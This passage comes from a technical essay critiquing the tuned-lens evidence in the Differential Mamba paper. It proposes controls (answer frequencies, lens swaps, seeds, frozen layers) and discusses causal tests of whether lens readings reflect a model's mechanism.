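| Mamba | 2.577 | not tested |
| Diff-S6 | 2.520 | 2.512 |
| Diff-Mamba | 2.508 | 2.493 |

Diff-S6 did worse than Diff-Mamba but better than Mamba. With normalisation, it achieved about three quarters of Diff-Mamba's total gain, so most of the benefit on this test came from subtracting the inner layer.

Schneider and colleagues then trained Mamba and Diff-Mamba from scratch with three random seeds on three data sets, all drawn from Wikipedia.

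| Data set | Layers | Mamba perplexity | Diff-Mamba perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 6 | 22.416 | 22.215 |
| WikiText-103 | 12 | 20.413 | 20.012 |
| Text8 | 6 | 2.416 | 2.396 |
| Text8 | 12 | 2.525 | 2.479 |
| Enwik8 | 6 | 2.321 | 2.314 |
| Enwik8 | 12 | 2.422 | 2.381 |

Diff-Mamba did better in every comparison, by 0.3% to 2%, with 1% to 2% more parameters. The gap of 0.046 on Text8 is a difference in perplexity, though Schneider and colleagues describe it as bits per byte. In bits, the gap is log₂(2.525/2.479), or about 0.027.

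*Differential Mamba* also reports that the gains are larger with 12 layers and suggests that upper layers, which handle longer and more complex dependencies, benefit most from subtraction. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, because the 12-layer models used different dropout and batch sizes from the 6-layer ones, and in some cases a different learning rate. On Text8 and Enwik8, the 12-layer models also did worse than the 6-layer models in both architectures, which suggests that the training settings mattered at least as much as the depth.

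In a larger test, Schneider and colleagues trained 48-layer models with about 370 million parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens of the Pile. The best version alternated Mamba and Diff-Mamba layers. It lowered perplexity from 11.212 to 11.081 on the Pile's test set and from 28.064 to 26.619 on PG19, a collection of books. The lens experiment did not use these models.

### The lens experiment

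Instead, Schneider and colleagues modified an existing model. Their procedure was as follows.

1. Take a version of Mamba-2 with 48 layers and 370 million parameters, already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile.
2. Make a second version in which the last 12 layers are Diff-Mamba layers, loading half of each old layer's parameters into M₁ and half into M₂.
3. Fine-tune both versions on 2 billion tokens of PG19, in 4,000 steps with the same settings.
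4. Fine-tune both on BABILong, a benchmark that hides the facts needed for a simple question in long passages of natural text. This takes 500 steps of 6 questions each, and the loss counts only the answer.
5. Train a tuned lens for each model on the Pile's validation set, with settings like those of Belrose and colleagues.
6. Run the models on about 2,000 held-out BABILong questions of up to 1,000 tokens, record the needle probability at every layer, and average it over the questions.

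The average needle probability was higher in Diff-Mamba than in Mamba at most layers. According to Schneider and colleagues, the difference was largest in the early layers, where it reached "several orders of magnitude". They use the needle probability to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio, although it does not measure noise separately, and conclude that the analysis "empirically demonstrates that Diff-Mamba produces less noisy representations".

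The size of the gap is hard to establish from the plot because its logarithmic axis has labels only at 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. If every power of ten in the range has a label, as is usual, the axis covers less than three orders of magnitude, so the early gap could be a factor of several hundred at most.

The axis also gives its unit as per cent. If that is correct, the average needle probability stays below 1% at every layer, including the last, even though the fine-tuned models answered between 9% and 37% of the 1,000-token questions correctly, depending on the task. Either the label is wrong or the accuracy test scored answers differently. The unit matters especially for the early layers. A word such as "kitchen" makes up very roughly a few thousandths of one per cent of English text, so a lens that has learned only how common the word is could produce a value near 0.001%. A value near 0.1% would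 need another explanation.

### Retrieval results for the same models

Schneider and colleagues tested retrieval on five BABILong tasks at eight text lengths, before and after fine-tuning on BABILong. The next table averages their scores over the five tasks. A length of zero means the text contains the task's own sentences and no filler.

| Fine-tuning on BABILong | Length in tokens | Mamba, % correct | Diff-Mamba, % correct |
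|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 31.8 | 33.6 |
| Before | 1,000 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| Before | 64,000 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| After | 0 | 19.7 | 24.1 |
| After | 1,000 | 20.3 | 22.5 |
| After | 64,000 | 11.1 | 15.5 |

After the fine-tuning, Diff-Mamba scored higher in 34 of the 40 combinations of task and length, including every one at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Its largest relative lead was on the third task, where it scored 2.11 times as high as Mamba. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the converted model handles long texts better. Before the fine-tuning, ordinary Mamba did better on all five tasks at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. Diff-Mamba's average was slightly higher without filler, but clearly higher only from 8,000 tokens up. Schneider and colleagues attribute the weaker results to disruption from the conversion, which training on 2 billion tokens didn't fully repair.

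The lens experiment used questions of up to 1,000 tokens. After the fine-tuning, Diff-Mamba's average score was about 1.2 times Mamba's without filler and 1.1 times at 1,000 tokens. If Diff-Mamba's probability for the needle in early layers was hundreds of times higher than Mamba's, nearly all of that lead had disappeared by the time the models answered. The experiment did not include questions of 64,000 tokens, where the ratio of scores was 1.4 and noise from irrelevant text should matter most.

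Fine-tuning did little to improve scores, even at the lengths used in training. Without filler, Mamba's score fell by 12 percentage points and Diff-Mamba's by 9.5. At 1,000 tokens, Mamba's score fell by about 4 points and Diff-Mamba's rose by 1. The 500 training steps covered 3,000 questions, less than a fifth of the roughly 17,000 available. The lens experiment therefore compared two models that had learned the tasks badly, and fine-tuning had lowered Mamba's scores more.

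At 1,000 tokens, both models scored below chance (17%) on the second and third tasks, where the answer is one of six places. When a model gets most questions wrong, its average needle probability may reflect little more than how likely the model is to output any place name.

### The first 36 layers

The conversion replaced only layers 37 to 48, so by this description the first 36 layers are ordinary Mamba blocks in both models. The hidden state after layer 36 depends only on the text, the embeddings and the weights of those 36 layers. Later layers cannot affect it, even through earlier tokens, because each layer's recurrent state feeds only that layer and the ones above it. The hidden states up to layer 36 are therefore computed without any subtraction.

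A gap in needle probability in the early layers therefore can't come from subtraction in those layers, yet Schneider and colleagues report the largest gap there. The lens comparison may still directly reflect the differential design, but only in the last quarter of the curves.

Even between layers 36 and 48, the comparison has to account for the lead that Diff-Mamba already had. Suppose the needle probability were 0.01 in Diff-Mamba and 0.001 in Mamba after layer 36, and 0.22 and 0.20 after layer 48. Diff-Mamba would be ahead at both points, but its converted layers would have raised the probability 22-fold, while Mamba's ordinary layers raised it 200-fold. These numbers are invented, but the reported results also show a large early lead and similar accuracy at the end. To credit the converted layers with reducing noise, one would need to find that the lead grows between layers 36 and 48,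 preferably in log-odds, which don't level off near certainty as probabilities do.

### What could still produce an early gap

The most direct route is training. When the models were fine-tuning on PG19, the gradient for the weights of an early layer, say layer 5, had the form

∂L/∂θ₅ = (∂L/∂h₃₆) × (∂h₃₆/∂θ₅)

where L is the loss and θ₅ stands for the layer's weights. The first factor depends on everything above layer 36, and that part of the model differed. The converted model also began with a much higher loss, because its top 12 layers no longer worked together properly. Its lower layers may have adapted by doing more of the prediction themselves, so that a lens could read an answer from them sooner.

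If this is what happened, the difference in the hidden states is real, and the new architecture indirectly caused it. Fine-tuning with Diff-Mamba layers on top might cause the lower layers to store facts more cleanly, which would support a weaker form of the paper's conclusion. But disrupting the top 12 layers in any other way and then applying the same fine-tuning might have the same effect, without any subtraction.

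The Mamba models studied by Paulo and colleagues use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If this Mamba-2 model does too, training that adjusts the matrix for the output also changes the first hidden state of every token. A difference between the models' top layers could then affect layer 1 without passing through the layers in between.

The BABILong fine-tuning could have added to the gap. It trained the models to give a place or a name after the word "Answer:", and the position of that word is enough to predict this type of answer. After fine-tuning, the probability of places and names may rise at, say, layer 5 in one model and layer 20 in the other. The first model would then have a higher needle probability in the early layers even if neither had identified the correct answer. Schneider and colleagues averaged their fine-tuned retrieval scores over three seeds, but they don't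 report how many seeds they used for the lens curves or how much the curves vary.

The lenses themselves are another possible cause. A tuned lens is trained to match its own model's final output, so two models with identical early layers would still get different early lenses if their outputs differed. Immediately after the conversion, before any fine-tuning, layers 1 to 36 were still exact copies, but the converted model's output had changed. Lenses trained at that point would have given different readings from the same hidden states.

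Readings from early layers come largely from averages that the lens has learned, as Gurnee and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those averages include how often the model predicts each word. After 500 steps of training on answers alone, a model may predict words such as "kitchen" too often in ordinary text as well. Suppose one model gives "kitchen" an average probability of 0.00002 on the Pile and the other gives it 0.002. If the lenses reproduced only these averages, they would show a hundredfold gap in every early layer on every question whose answer is "kitchen", even though the readings would not depend on the question.

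### The code and the published version

Whether this last explanation can apply depends on whether the lenses were trained before or after the BABILong fine-tuning, and the paper and the code differ on this point. According to the paper's appendix, the lenses were for the models after that fine-tuning. In a public copy of the code by Schneider and colleagues, the instructions are to train the lens on the model trained only on PG19, then use "the compatible lens" to evaluate the model also trained on BABILong.

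If the experiment followed the instructions, the lenses can't have learned averages from BABILong, but they would have been applied to a model they weren't trained on. The resulting loss of accuracy may have differed between Mamba and Diff-Mamba, because fine-tuning may have changed one model more than the other.

The instructions also run the evaluation with a script named "test_babilong_0k.py", and BABILong uses "0k" to label questions without filler. If the script used only those questions, the experiment tested how the models handle a short list of facts, with hardly any of the irrelevant context that differential design should suppress. But the paper describes questions of up to 1,000 tokens, which could include a mixture of lengths, and the script's name may be left over from an earlier version. The commands are also examples and may not have produced the plot.

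The paper first appeared in July 2025 and then in the proceedings of the IJCNLP-AACL conference that December. In the proceedings abstract, Schneider and colleagues still present their empirical analyses as evidence that Diff-Mamba "effectively mitigates the overallocation problem". They are more cautious about causes in the July discussion, where they describe the lens result as empirical support for the noise explanation but call the reasons for the success of differential design "largely unexplored".

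No one appears to have published a replication of the lens experiment. The public copy of the code updates its dependencies but adds no results. No other architecture paper seems to have used needle probabilities from a tuned lens to measure noise. The closest studies are Lopardo and colleagues' comparison of tied and untied OLMo models, which used the lens to study embeddings, and Paulo and colleagues' comparison of Mamba, RWKV and transformers, which didn't rank the architectures by noise.

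A replication would not have to repeat the conversion, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts the weights of a Diff-Mamba model, nadavsc's *diffmamba2-370M*, in a 1.5-gigabyte file. At four bytes per parameter, the file would hold about 375 million parameters, the size Schneider and colleagues give for the model that alternates Mamba and Diff-Mamba layers. If the file contains that model, subtraction happens throughout its depth, so a lens could test whether Diff-Mamba layers directly affect early hidden states. The comparison would also need an ordinary Mamba trained on the same 50 billion tokens, because the standard public version was trained on six times as many.

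## Controls that separate noise from other differences between the models

Even if both architectures were trained from scratch on the same text, a gap in needle probability could come from how common the answers are, from the lenses, from skill at the task, from fine-tuning or from chance. Each explanation predicts something that lower noise does not, so a control can test it. The controls described here for Mamba and Diff-Mamba are proposals, and Schneider and colleagues report none of them for their lens experiment.

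### Tasks that only the probe can learn

The general form of this reasoning comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). When a probe finds parts of speech in hidden states, the hidden states may encode them, or the probe may just have learned which label goes with which word. To measure the second possibility, Hewitt and Liang built a control task that gives every word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. Each of the 45 tags is about as common as in the real task. Grammar doesn't help to predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

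Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task may reflect a greater capacity to memorise. Restricting the linear probe's matrix to rank 10 raised selectivity to 33.0 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. This suggests that a low-rank tuned lens is a useful second check.

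Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a result. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, so a probe there relies on it more. Similarly, if one architecture makes the name in the question easier to recover from an early hidden state, a lens might give the needle a higher probability even though the model retains no more information about the needle.

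Control tasks have a weakness too, because high accuracy on one may reflect the model as much as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that the paper's other experiments had shown to be highly selective still reached 74.48% on a random-tag task. The paper attributes this to the mistaken assumption that hidden states can't help a probe predict random labels. They do help when they encode word identity.

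A control can also test one specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict when copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run recovers the answer. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes scored higher than the control probes by an average of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

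### Answer frequencies

In a needle task, the first thing to check is whether a lens has learned which answers are common. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) reports how often each answer occurs in the benchmark's first five tasks. The last column of the table shows the average needle probability for a lens that ignores the text and always assigns each answer a probability equal to its frequency.

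| Example question | Possible answers | Least and most common answer, % | Needle probability from frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Mary? | 6 | 14.9 and 18.7 | 0.168 |
| Where is the apple? | 6 | 14.6 and 18.7 | 0.167 |
| Where was the football before the bathroom? | 6 | 13.3 and 21.5 | 0.171 |
| What is south of the bathroom? | 6 | 15.3 and 17.7 | 0.167 |
| What did Bill give to Fred? | 7 | 9.5 and 18.9 | 0.152 |

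The answers to the first four tasks are places such as "kitchen" and "garden". Suppose the lens on one model gives each of the six places a probability of about 0.17, regardless of the text. The lens on the other model is tuned to general text and gives each place 0.00001, also regardless of the text. The needle probabilities differ by a factor of about 17,000, although neither reading contains any information about the needle. The log-odds of the needle against the other five places show no gap, since they are −1.61 nats for both lenses. Computing them requires only the lens's scores for the other five places as well as the needle.

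Researchers should also report results separately for each task, because some answers are easier to guess than others. Schneider and colleagues write that their BABILong training questions came from "all tasks", and the benchmark includes yes-or-no questions. If their lens test included any of these, a lens reading could give the right answer a probability of 0.5 without using the text.

Two further controls measure how much the lens's output depends on the text. The first is the bias-only readout, which removes information about the needle but also the information that the current position follows the word "Answer:". A lens may favour place names just because of that position. The second control is to run the models on texts without the needle, which keeps the question format.

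Removing the needle can change the correct answer instead of leaving the question without one. In one of Kuratov and colleagues' sample texts, Mary moves to the office and later to the hallway, so the answer is "hallway". Deleting the last move makes "office" correct. It also deletes the only sentence that places anyone in the hallway, which matters because a model may raise the probability of any word it has recently processed. A second edit, changing that sentence to "Daniel moved to the hallway", keeps the word and breaks only its link to Mary. The filler also needs checking, because Kuratov and colleagues warn that the books it comes from may mention the same places. For questions that depend on two or three facts, BABILong records which facts are relevant, so a script can make the edits.

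If answer frequencies explain the gap between Mamba and Diff-Mamba, the gap should be just as large in the edited texts. If Diff-Mamba's hidden states represent the needle more clearly, its log-odds should fall further than Mamba's when the edit breaks the link. This control requires no training. Running both models on the original and two edited versions of 2,000 questions, each up to 1,000 tokens long, takes at most 12 million tokens, less than a fifth of the text needed to train one lens.

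*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a control of this kind. An adapter is a small trained network that passes image content to a language model. On images with a cat but no dog, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cat's patches until about layer 45, and that ranking can't have come from a dog in the image. The J-lens, which is built from causal effects, distinguished the two animals starting at the first layer. The test shows that a lens can favor one word through many layers. It doesn't show that either lens is generally more reliable, because it used only twelve images and the logit lens did better than the J-lens in the late layers of three smaller models.

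### Differences between the lenses

A gap that remains on the edited texts may still depend on how well each lens extracts the needle. The simplest control is to train five lenses per model with different random seeds. If the gap between Mamba and Diff-Mamba is no larger than the spread between seeds, it is not evidence of a difference between the models. Training all ten lenses requires about 655 million tokens, which would take less than a day on eight GPUs at the speed Belrose and colleagues report.

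The next step is to train lenses on BABILong text as well as on general text. If the gap appears only with general-text lenses, one of them probably fits the task's prompts badly. If it appears with both kinds, a poor fit to unfamiliar text is less likely to be the cause.

The distillation loss does less to keep a lens from learning the task itself when the lens is trained on task text. This loss compares the lens's output with the model's own, so on general text it doesn't train the lens to produce answers that the model can't. On task text, a model that answers nearly every question correctly provides nearly the same targets as the true labels, so the lens can learn the task much as an ordinary probe would. A more accurate model also provides its lens with more accurate targets, so a difference in accuracy at the last layer can then become a difference in the lens readings at layer 5.

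The loss also doesn't prevent a lens from memorising answers, learning their frequencies, or exploiting correlations, including those behind the tendency to skip ahead that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes. With hidden states of 1,024 entries, a linear readout can usually fit any set of answers to about 1,000 questions, even random answers. Task-text lenses therefore need to be trained on many more questions than that and evaluated on separate ones.

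A control task can measure how much such a lens learns by itself. One version would assign each person a random place, so that the target is always "garden" for questions about Mary and "office" for questions about Daniel. A translator trained on these targets can succeed by recognising the name, without using the needle. If the lens on Diff-Mamba outperforms the lens on Mamba by the same margin on the real task and on this control, the names may be easier to read in Diff-Mamba, and the result on the real task is weak evidence about the needle.

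The first 36 layers of the two models began with the same weights, which allows a stronger test. Their coordinates may still be close enough for each model's lens to work on the other model's hidden states. The whole lens should be swapped, including the final normalisation and the unembedding, since fine-tuning may have changed those too. The next table gives invented results for one early layer, as base-10 logarithms of the needle probability.

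| Hidden states | Mamba's lens | Diff-Mamba's lens |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | −5.0 | −3.2 |
| Diff-Mamba | −4.8 | −3.0 |

With their own lenses, the models differ by a factor of 100. Changing the lens accounts for 1.8 of the 2 orders of magnitude, and changing the hidden states for the other 0.2. If the hidden states were responsible, the gap would appear between the rows regardless of the lens.

The exchange requires no new training, but it is inconclusive if both lenses fit badly on the other model's hidden states, because fine-tuning has then moved the coordinates too far apart. A third lens, trained on the original Mamba-2 before either version was fine-tuned, would not favour either model's output, but it would require one more training run. Neither test works directly in layers 37 to 48, where conversion changed one model's weights before any fine-tuning.

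### Unequal skill at the task

A model that answers more questions correctly may have higher needle probabilities in its middle layers simply because it retrieves more answers. One control is to compare checkpoints of the two models that have the same final accuracy. Another is to use only questions that both models answer correctly. If better retrieval explains the gap in needle probabilities, the gap should shrink or vanish in these comparisons.

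The existing models are poorly suited to the second control. After fine-tuning, their average accuracy on 1,000-token questions was about 20% for Mamba and 22% for Diff-Mamba. If their correct answers were unrelated, they would share only about 90 of 2,000 questions, and many of those would be correct by chance. About three quarters of Mamba's correct answers and two thirds of Diff-Mamba's would be correct by chance if the five tasks are treated as one and each model either answers a question reliably or picks an answer at random.

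A stricter selection would test each question with each of the six places in the needle and keep only the questions that both models answer correctly all six times. A model that always answers "kitchen" is right on only one of the six versions, so it fails this test. The test takes six times as much evaluation compute, which is still small compared with training.

The models also need to learn the task better first. Kuratov and colleagues fine-tuned a 130-million-parameter Mamba on each task, starting with short texts and lengthening them in stages. Each stage had 10,000 steps of 128 examples, except the last, which was longer. The first two stages, which reach about 1,000 tokens, used 2.56 million examples, compared with Schneider and colleagues' 3,000, though many of the 2.56 million repeated a question with new filler text. The full procedure took Kuratov and colleagues two to three days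 per task on four H100 GPUs, and the resulting models far outperformed much larger language models that had no such training. A comparison limited to 1,000 tokens could stop after two stages, but both models would have to be trained with several seeds.

Matching on accuracy can also hide a real effect. If Diff-Mamba is more accurate because it has less noise, matching removes some of the evidence for that lower noise. Diff-Mamba may therefore be less noisy even if the gap disappears after matching, though a gap that remains is evidence against skill as the explanation. In the published comparison, final accuracy differed so little that skill alone is unlikely to explain a large early gap.

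### Conversion and fine-tuning

Diff-Mamba's recovery from the conversion could have produced the early gap by changing the lower layers. The most direct control is to freeze the embeddings and the first 36 layers of both models during all fine-tuning, which would make their hidden states identical up to layer 36. Any gap that remained in those layers must then come from the lenses. If the gap disappeared, changes to the lower layers during fine-tuning would be the likely cause of the published one. Both models would also enter layer 37 with the same information, so a gap that opened from there onwards would be much better evidence about the converted layers. Training would take slightly less compute than in the original experiment, because the gradients stop at layer 37, but the converted model may recover less fully.

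Testing whether subtraction matters requires a third model whose last 12 layers have been disturbed without adding subtraction. One way is to reset a random share of the weights in the ordinary Mamba blocks, with the size of the share chosen so that the loss on PG19 starts as high as the converted model's. The third model then gets the same fine-tuning on PG19 and BABILong as the other two. If recovery from the disturbance causes the early gap, this model should show a similar lead over ordinary Mamba. If subtraction causes it, only Diff-Mamba should be ahead. A result in between would suggest that both contribute. The main drawback is that this control needs another fine-tuning run on 2 billion tokens for each seed.

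Adding the two halves of each converted layer instead of subtracting them is a weak control for Diff-Mamba. In Schneider and colleagues' formula, each Mamba block ends in a linear map whose sign training can reverse, so a layer that starts as M₁ + λM₂ can learn to compute M₁ − λM₂, and vice versa. The control therefore tests only whether it matters that training starts from a subtraction. In differential attention, training can't turn a sum into a difference in this way, because both attention maps contain only positive weights and multiply the same values.

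Using a pair of models trained from scratch avoids conversion. The models that Schneider and colleagues trained on 50 billion tokens of the Pile would work. They include the ordinary Mamba, the alternating model, and one made only of Diff-Mamba layers, all similar in size at 368 to 382 million parameters. Anyone who has all the weights could train lenses on these models with little compute. Training a new pair would take 25 times as many tokens per model as the PG19 fine-tuning.

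The alternating model also allows a comparison within one network. If subtraction makes the needle clearer, the log-odds should rise more across the Diff-Mamba layers than across the Mamba layers next to them. Differences in training data, final accuracy or answer frequencies can't explain this difference, since both kinds of layer belong to the same model. The two kinds may still have learned different functions, so the result would support the noise explanation without proving it.

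The long-text results for the same models support it less than they seem to. On the LongCrawl64 collection, the alternating model's loss stayed at about 9.98 per token at every length, while ordinary Mamba's rose with length. If the unit is nats, 9.98 is close to the 10.8 nats of a random guess among 50,000 tokens, and far above the 2.4 nats that correspond to the same model's perplexity on the Pile. Such a high loss suggests a problem with the test, perhaps in how the text was tokenised, so the flat curve is weak evidence of how well the model uses distant context.

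### Random variation between runs

A large number of questions can make a comparison look more certain than it is. If the difference in log-odds between two models has a standard deviation of 2 nats across questions, 2,000 questions give a 95% interval of only about ±0.09 nats for the average difference. But this interval applies only to these two trained models. If retraining an architecture with a new seed shifts its average by a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the 95% interval for the difference between architectures is about ±1.1 nats with three seeds per architecture and about ±0.7 with five. Adding more questions would hardly narrow these intervals.

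Variation between seeds is a problem on BABILong. Kuratov and colleagues tested a recurrent memory transformer, which carries information between segments of text in special memory tokens. They trained it three times per experiment, and its accuracy on texts longer than those used in training varied between runs. The lens comparison could use the three fine-tuned models per architecture that produced Schneider and colleagues' retrieval scores, so only the lenses would need training. But all of these models derive from one pretrained Mamba-2, so an interval computed from them would not cover variation from pretraining.

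Both models should answer the same questions, and the analyst should compute the confidence interval over questions from the difference between the models on each one. Edited versions of a question are not independent, so the analyst should resample them as a group. The analyst should also choose the measure and the range of layers in advance, because the largest gap among 48 layers will often look impressive by chance.

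### What to state in a report

- The exact checkpoint, training text and number of seeds for each lens, and its fit on the task's own prompts.
- The tasks and text lengths in the test, with the possible answers and their frequencies.
- Needle probability and log-odds at every layer, next to the bias-only readout and the results on edited texts.
- The readings after exchanging lenses, with the fit of each exchanged lens.
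- Each model's final accuracy, and the results on questions that both answer reliably.
- Which layers differ in design, and how each model was trained or converted.
- Separate intervals over questions and over training seeds.
- Any of these controls that the authors did not run, and the explanation that remains open as a result.

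## Testing whether the readings reflect the mechanism

Even if the gap in needle probability between Mamba and Diff-Mamba survived every control, showing that it comes from the hidden states, two claims would still lack evidence. The first is that the lens decodes information the model uses to answer. The second is that subtraction produces the gap by cancelling irrelevant content, as Schneider and colleagues believe. Testing either claim requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes something inside a running model and measures the effect on the output.

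### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A successful probe doesn't show that the model relies on what the probe finds. Barez and colleagues cite Belinkov's 2022 review of probing for this point. For example, suppose two entries of the hidden state, x and z, rise by the same amount when the answer is "kitchen", but later layers use only x. A probe can read the answer perfectly from z. Setting z to zero would ruin the probe's reading without changing the model's output.

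Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues developed in 2021, turns this idea into a test. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher trains a linear probe for some property, erases the probe's direction from the hidden state, and runs the rest of the model. If the direction is w, the erased state is

h̃ = h − [(h·w) / (w·w)] w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 1), this gives (−0.5, 0.5). Its dot product with w is zero, so the probe can no longer separate the cases. A new probe may still recover the property from a different direction, so the procedure trains another probe on the erased states, erases its direction too, and repeats.

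If the model then does worse at the task, it was using something along the erased directions, though perhaps not the property in question, since other information can share those directions. Erasing random directions with similar variance gives a baseline for the drop in performance. If the model does just as well, it may hold a second copy of the information or reach the answer by another route. Mamba always has another route, because the recurrent states of its later layers carry forward what earlier positions passed to them. Erasing the needle only at the answer position leaves those copies intact, so the erasure has to cover every position from the needle onwards.

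In a needle task, the most useful direction to erase is the one the lens uses to compare two answers, A_ℓᵀ(u_kitchen − u_garden). With six possible places, five such directions cover all the comparisons.

### Whether the lens and the model rely on the same directions

Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests on their lenses. Causal basis extraction finds the directions that matter most to the lens and checks whether they also matter to the model. It defines the influence of a direction v on a function f as

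σ(v; f) = average of D(f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)))

where r(h, v) is the hidden state after its component along v has changed to the mean for the text. The function f can be the lens or the rest of the model. The test goes as follows.

1. Find the direction with the greatest influence on the lens.
2. Among the directions at right angles to it, find the one with the greatest influence, and continue in the same way.
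3. Sort the directions by influence, because the search can miss the best one at any step.
4. Remove each direction in turn from the model's own hidden states at that layer, at every position, and run the remaining layers.
5. Compute the average KL divergence between the model's original output and its new one.

The search used 131,072 tokens from the Pile. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. Finding one would have suggested that the lens uses information the model doesn't. The model was slightly more sensitive than the lens, and removing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

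This is good evidence that the lens at that layer doesn't depend on information that later layers ignore. But some of the agreement may come from variance alone. Replacing a component with its mean changes the hidden state more if the component varies more, so a direction with a large variance will affect almost anything computed from the state. A stricter test would compare directions of equal variance. The correlation was also measured on ordinary text, where few positions depend on a fact far back in the text. For a claim about needles, the test should use the task's own prompts and measure the change at the answer position.

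Stimulus-response alignment tests whether altering a hidden state changes the lens's and the model's predictions in the same way. Belrose and colleagues replaced the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions at a layer with those from a randomly chosen text, at one position at a time. They call the change in the lens's distribution the stimulus and the change in the model's output the response. The alignment is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the change in each token's log-probability in the lens and the change in the model, with each token weighted by the probability that the model originally gave it.

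In Pythia 160M, the alignment rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. The rise with depth is weak evidence that the readings reflect the mechanism, because fewer layers separate later hidden states from the output. The comparison between the lenses is also imprecise, because each lens had its own ten directions and therefore its own interventions.

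Correlation doesn't measure whether the lens and the model change by similar amounts, which matters for needle probabilities. Suppose a replacement lowers the log-odds of "kitchen" against "office" by 2 in the lens and 0.2 in the model, and raises the log-odds of "garden" against "office" by the same amounts. The alignment is 1, although the lens's log-odds changed ten times as much as the model's. Anyone who uses this test to support a comparison of noise should also report the ratio of the two changes.

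Schneider and colleagues ran neither test on their lenses. Finding a full set of directions would take a lot of compute, because each layer needs as many searches as the hidden state has entries, but the ten most influential directions per layer would be enough for a first check.

### A lens built from causal effects

Gurnee and colleagues take a different approach with the J-lens, which has no training objective. It uses the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes whose entry in row i and column j is the change in output i per unit of a very small change in input j. For each layer, they compute the slopes of the final hidden states with respect to h_ℓ and average them:

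J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

The average covers 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens and all pairs of positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t, so it includes effects on later tokens. The reading is the softmax of W_U norm[J_ℓ h_ℓ]. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

In the toy model where the later layers only rotate the hidden state back by 90 degrees, the Jacobian is that rotation for every prompt, so the J-lens and the tuned lens agree. They can differ if the later layers compute something new. Suppose a model answers a question about the colour of the fourth planet by first computing "Mars" and then "red". On this prompt, moving the hidden state slightly along the "Mars" direction makes "red" more likely. But across a thousand unrelated texts, a hidden state that contains "Mars" mostly makes the model more likely to write "Mars" later in the text. Averaging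 the Jacobian over those texts therefore keeps the direction's effect on "Mars" and loses most of its effect on "red".

Gurnee and colleagues wrote six kinds of prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how highly each lens ranked the concept at that lens's best layer. The J-lens did best on all six kinds, though it only modestly beat the logit lens on multi-step questions and word associations. The tuned lens did worst. On a question like the one about Mars, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. But the tuned lens matched the model's own next-token prediction best at every depth, and the J-lens matched it worst.

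The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on word associations and poetry, largely because of how the test was designed. In these prompts, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so there is no reason to expect a lens trained to predict the next token to show a concept there.

The causal results are harder to attribute to the choice of position. On multi-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction that each lens assigns to the intermediate concept and measured the KL divergence in the model's output. Removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the tuned-lens or logit-lens direction. They also measured how strongly two concepts were present in a hidden state and swapped the two strengths, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. With J-lens directions, the model switched to the answer implied by the new concept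 substantially more often, at three model sizes. The removal result could mean only that J-lens directions disturb the model more, which is plausible for directions built from sensitivities. The swap is better evidence, because a random disturbance would rarely produce the correct answer to a different question.

### How both sets of results can hold

A lens can pass the tests of Belrose and colleagues and still output words that the model has not yet computed. Suppose the hidden state at layer 6 has an entry m that is 1 for Mars and −1 for Neptune, and later layers turn this into "red" or "blue". The tuned lens at layer 6 learns to map m straight to the colours, because that matches the model's output. Setting m to its mean of zero moves both the lens and the model to 50% red and 50% blue, so the direction has the same influence on both and their changes align perfectly. Yet the model has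 computed no colour at layer 6. The tests establish that the lens and the model depend on the same directions, but not that the model has already derived the words the lens assigns to them.

The experiments also covered different cases. The prompts for Claude always required a separate unspoken step, which small Pythia models seldom need on ordinary text. The correlation of 0.89 comes from a layer three quarters of the way through its model. In early layers, the lens's learned bias can supply most of its advantage. The reading then hardly depends on the input, so removing a direction barely changes it and causal basis extraction can find little.

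Skipping ahead is less of a threat to a needle task than to a question about Mars. A fixed map can learn that Mars is red, but it can't get "kitchen" from "Mary" alone, because Mary's location changes from text to text. The lens can still learn what kind of word comes next. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens does this, inferring the type of answer from early signals and then giving the most likely token of that type. On BABILong, that would raise the needle's probability in early layers but not its log-odds against the distractors.

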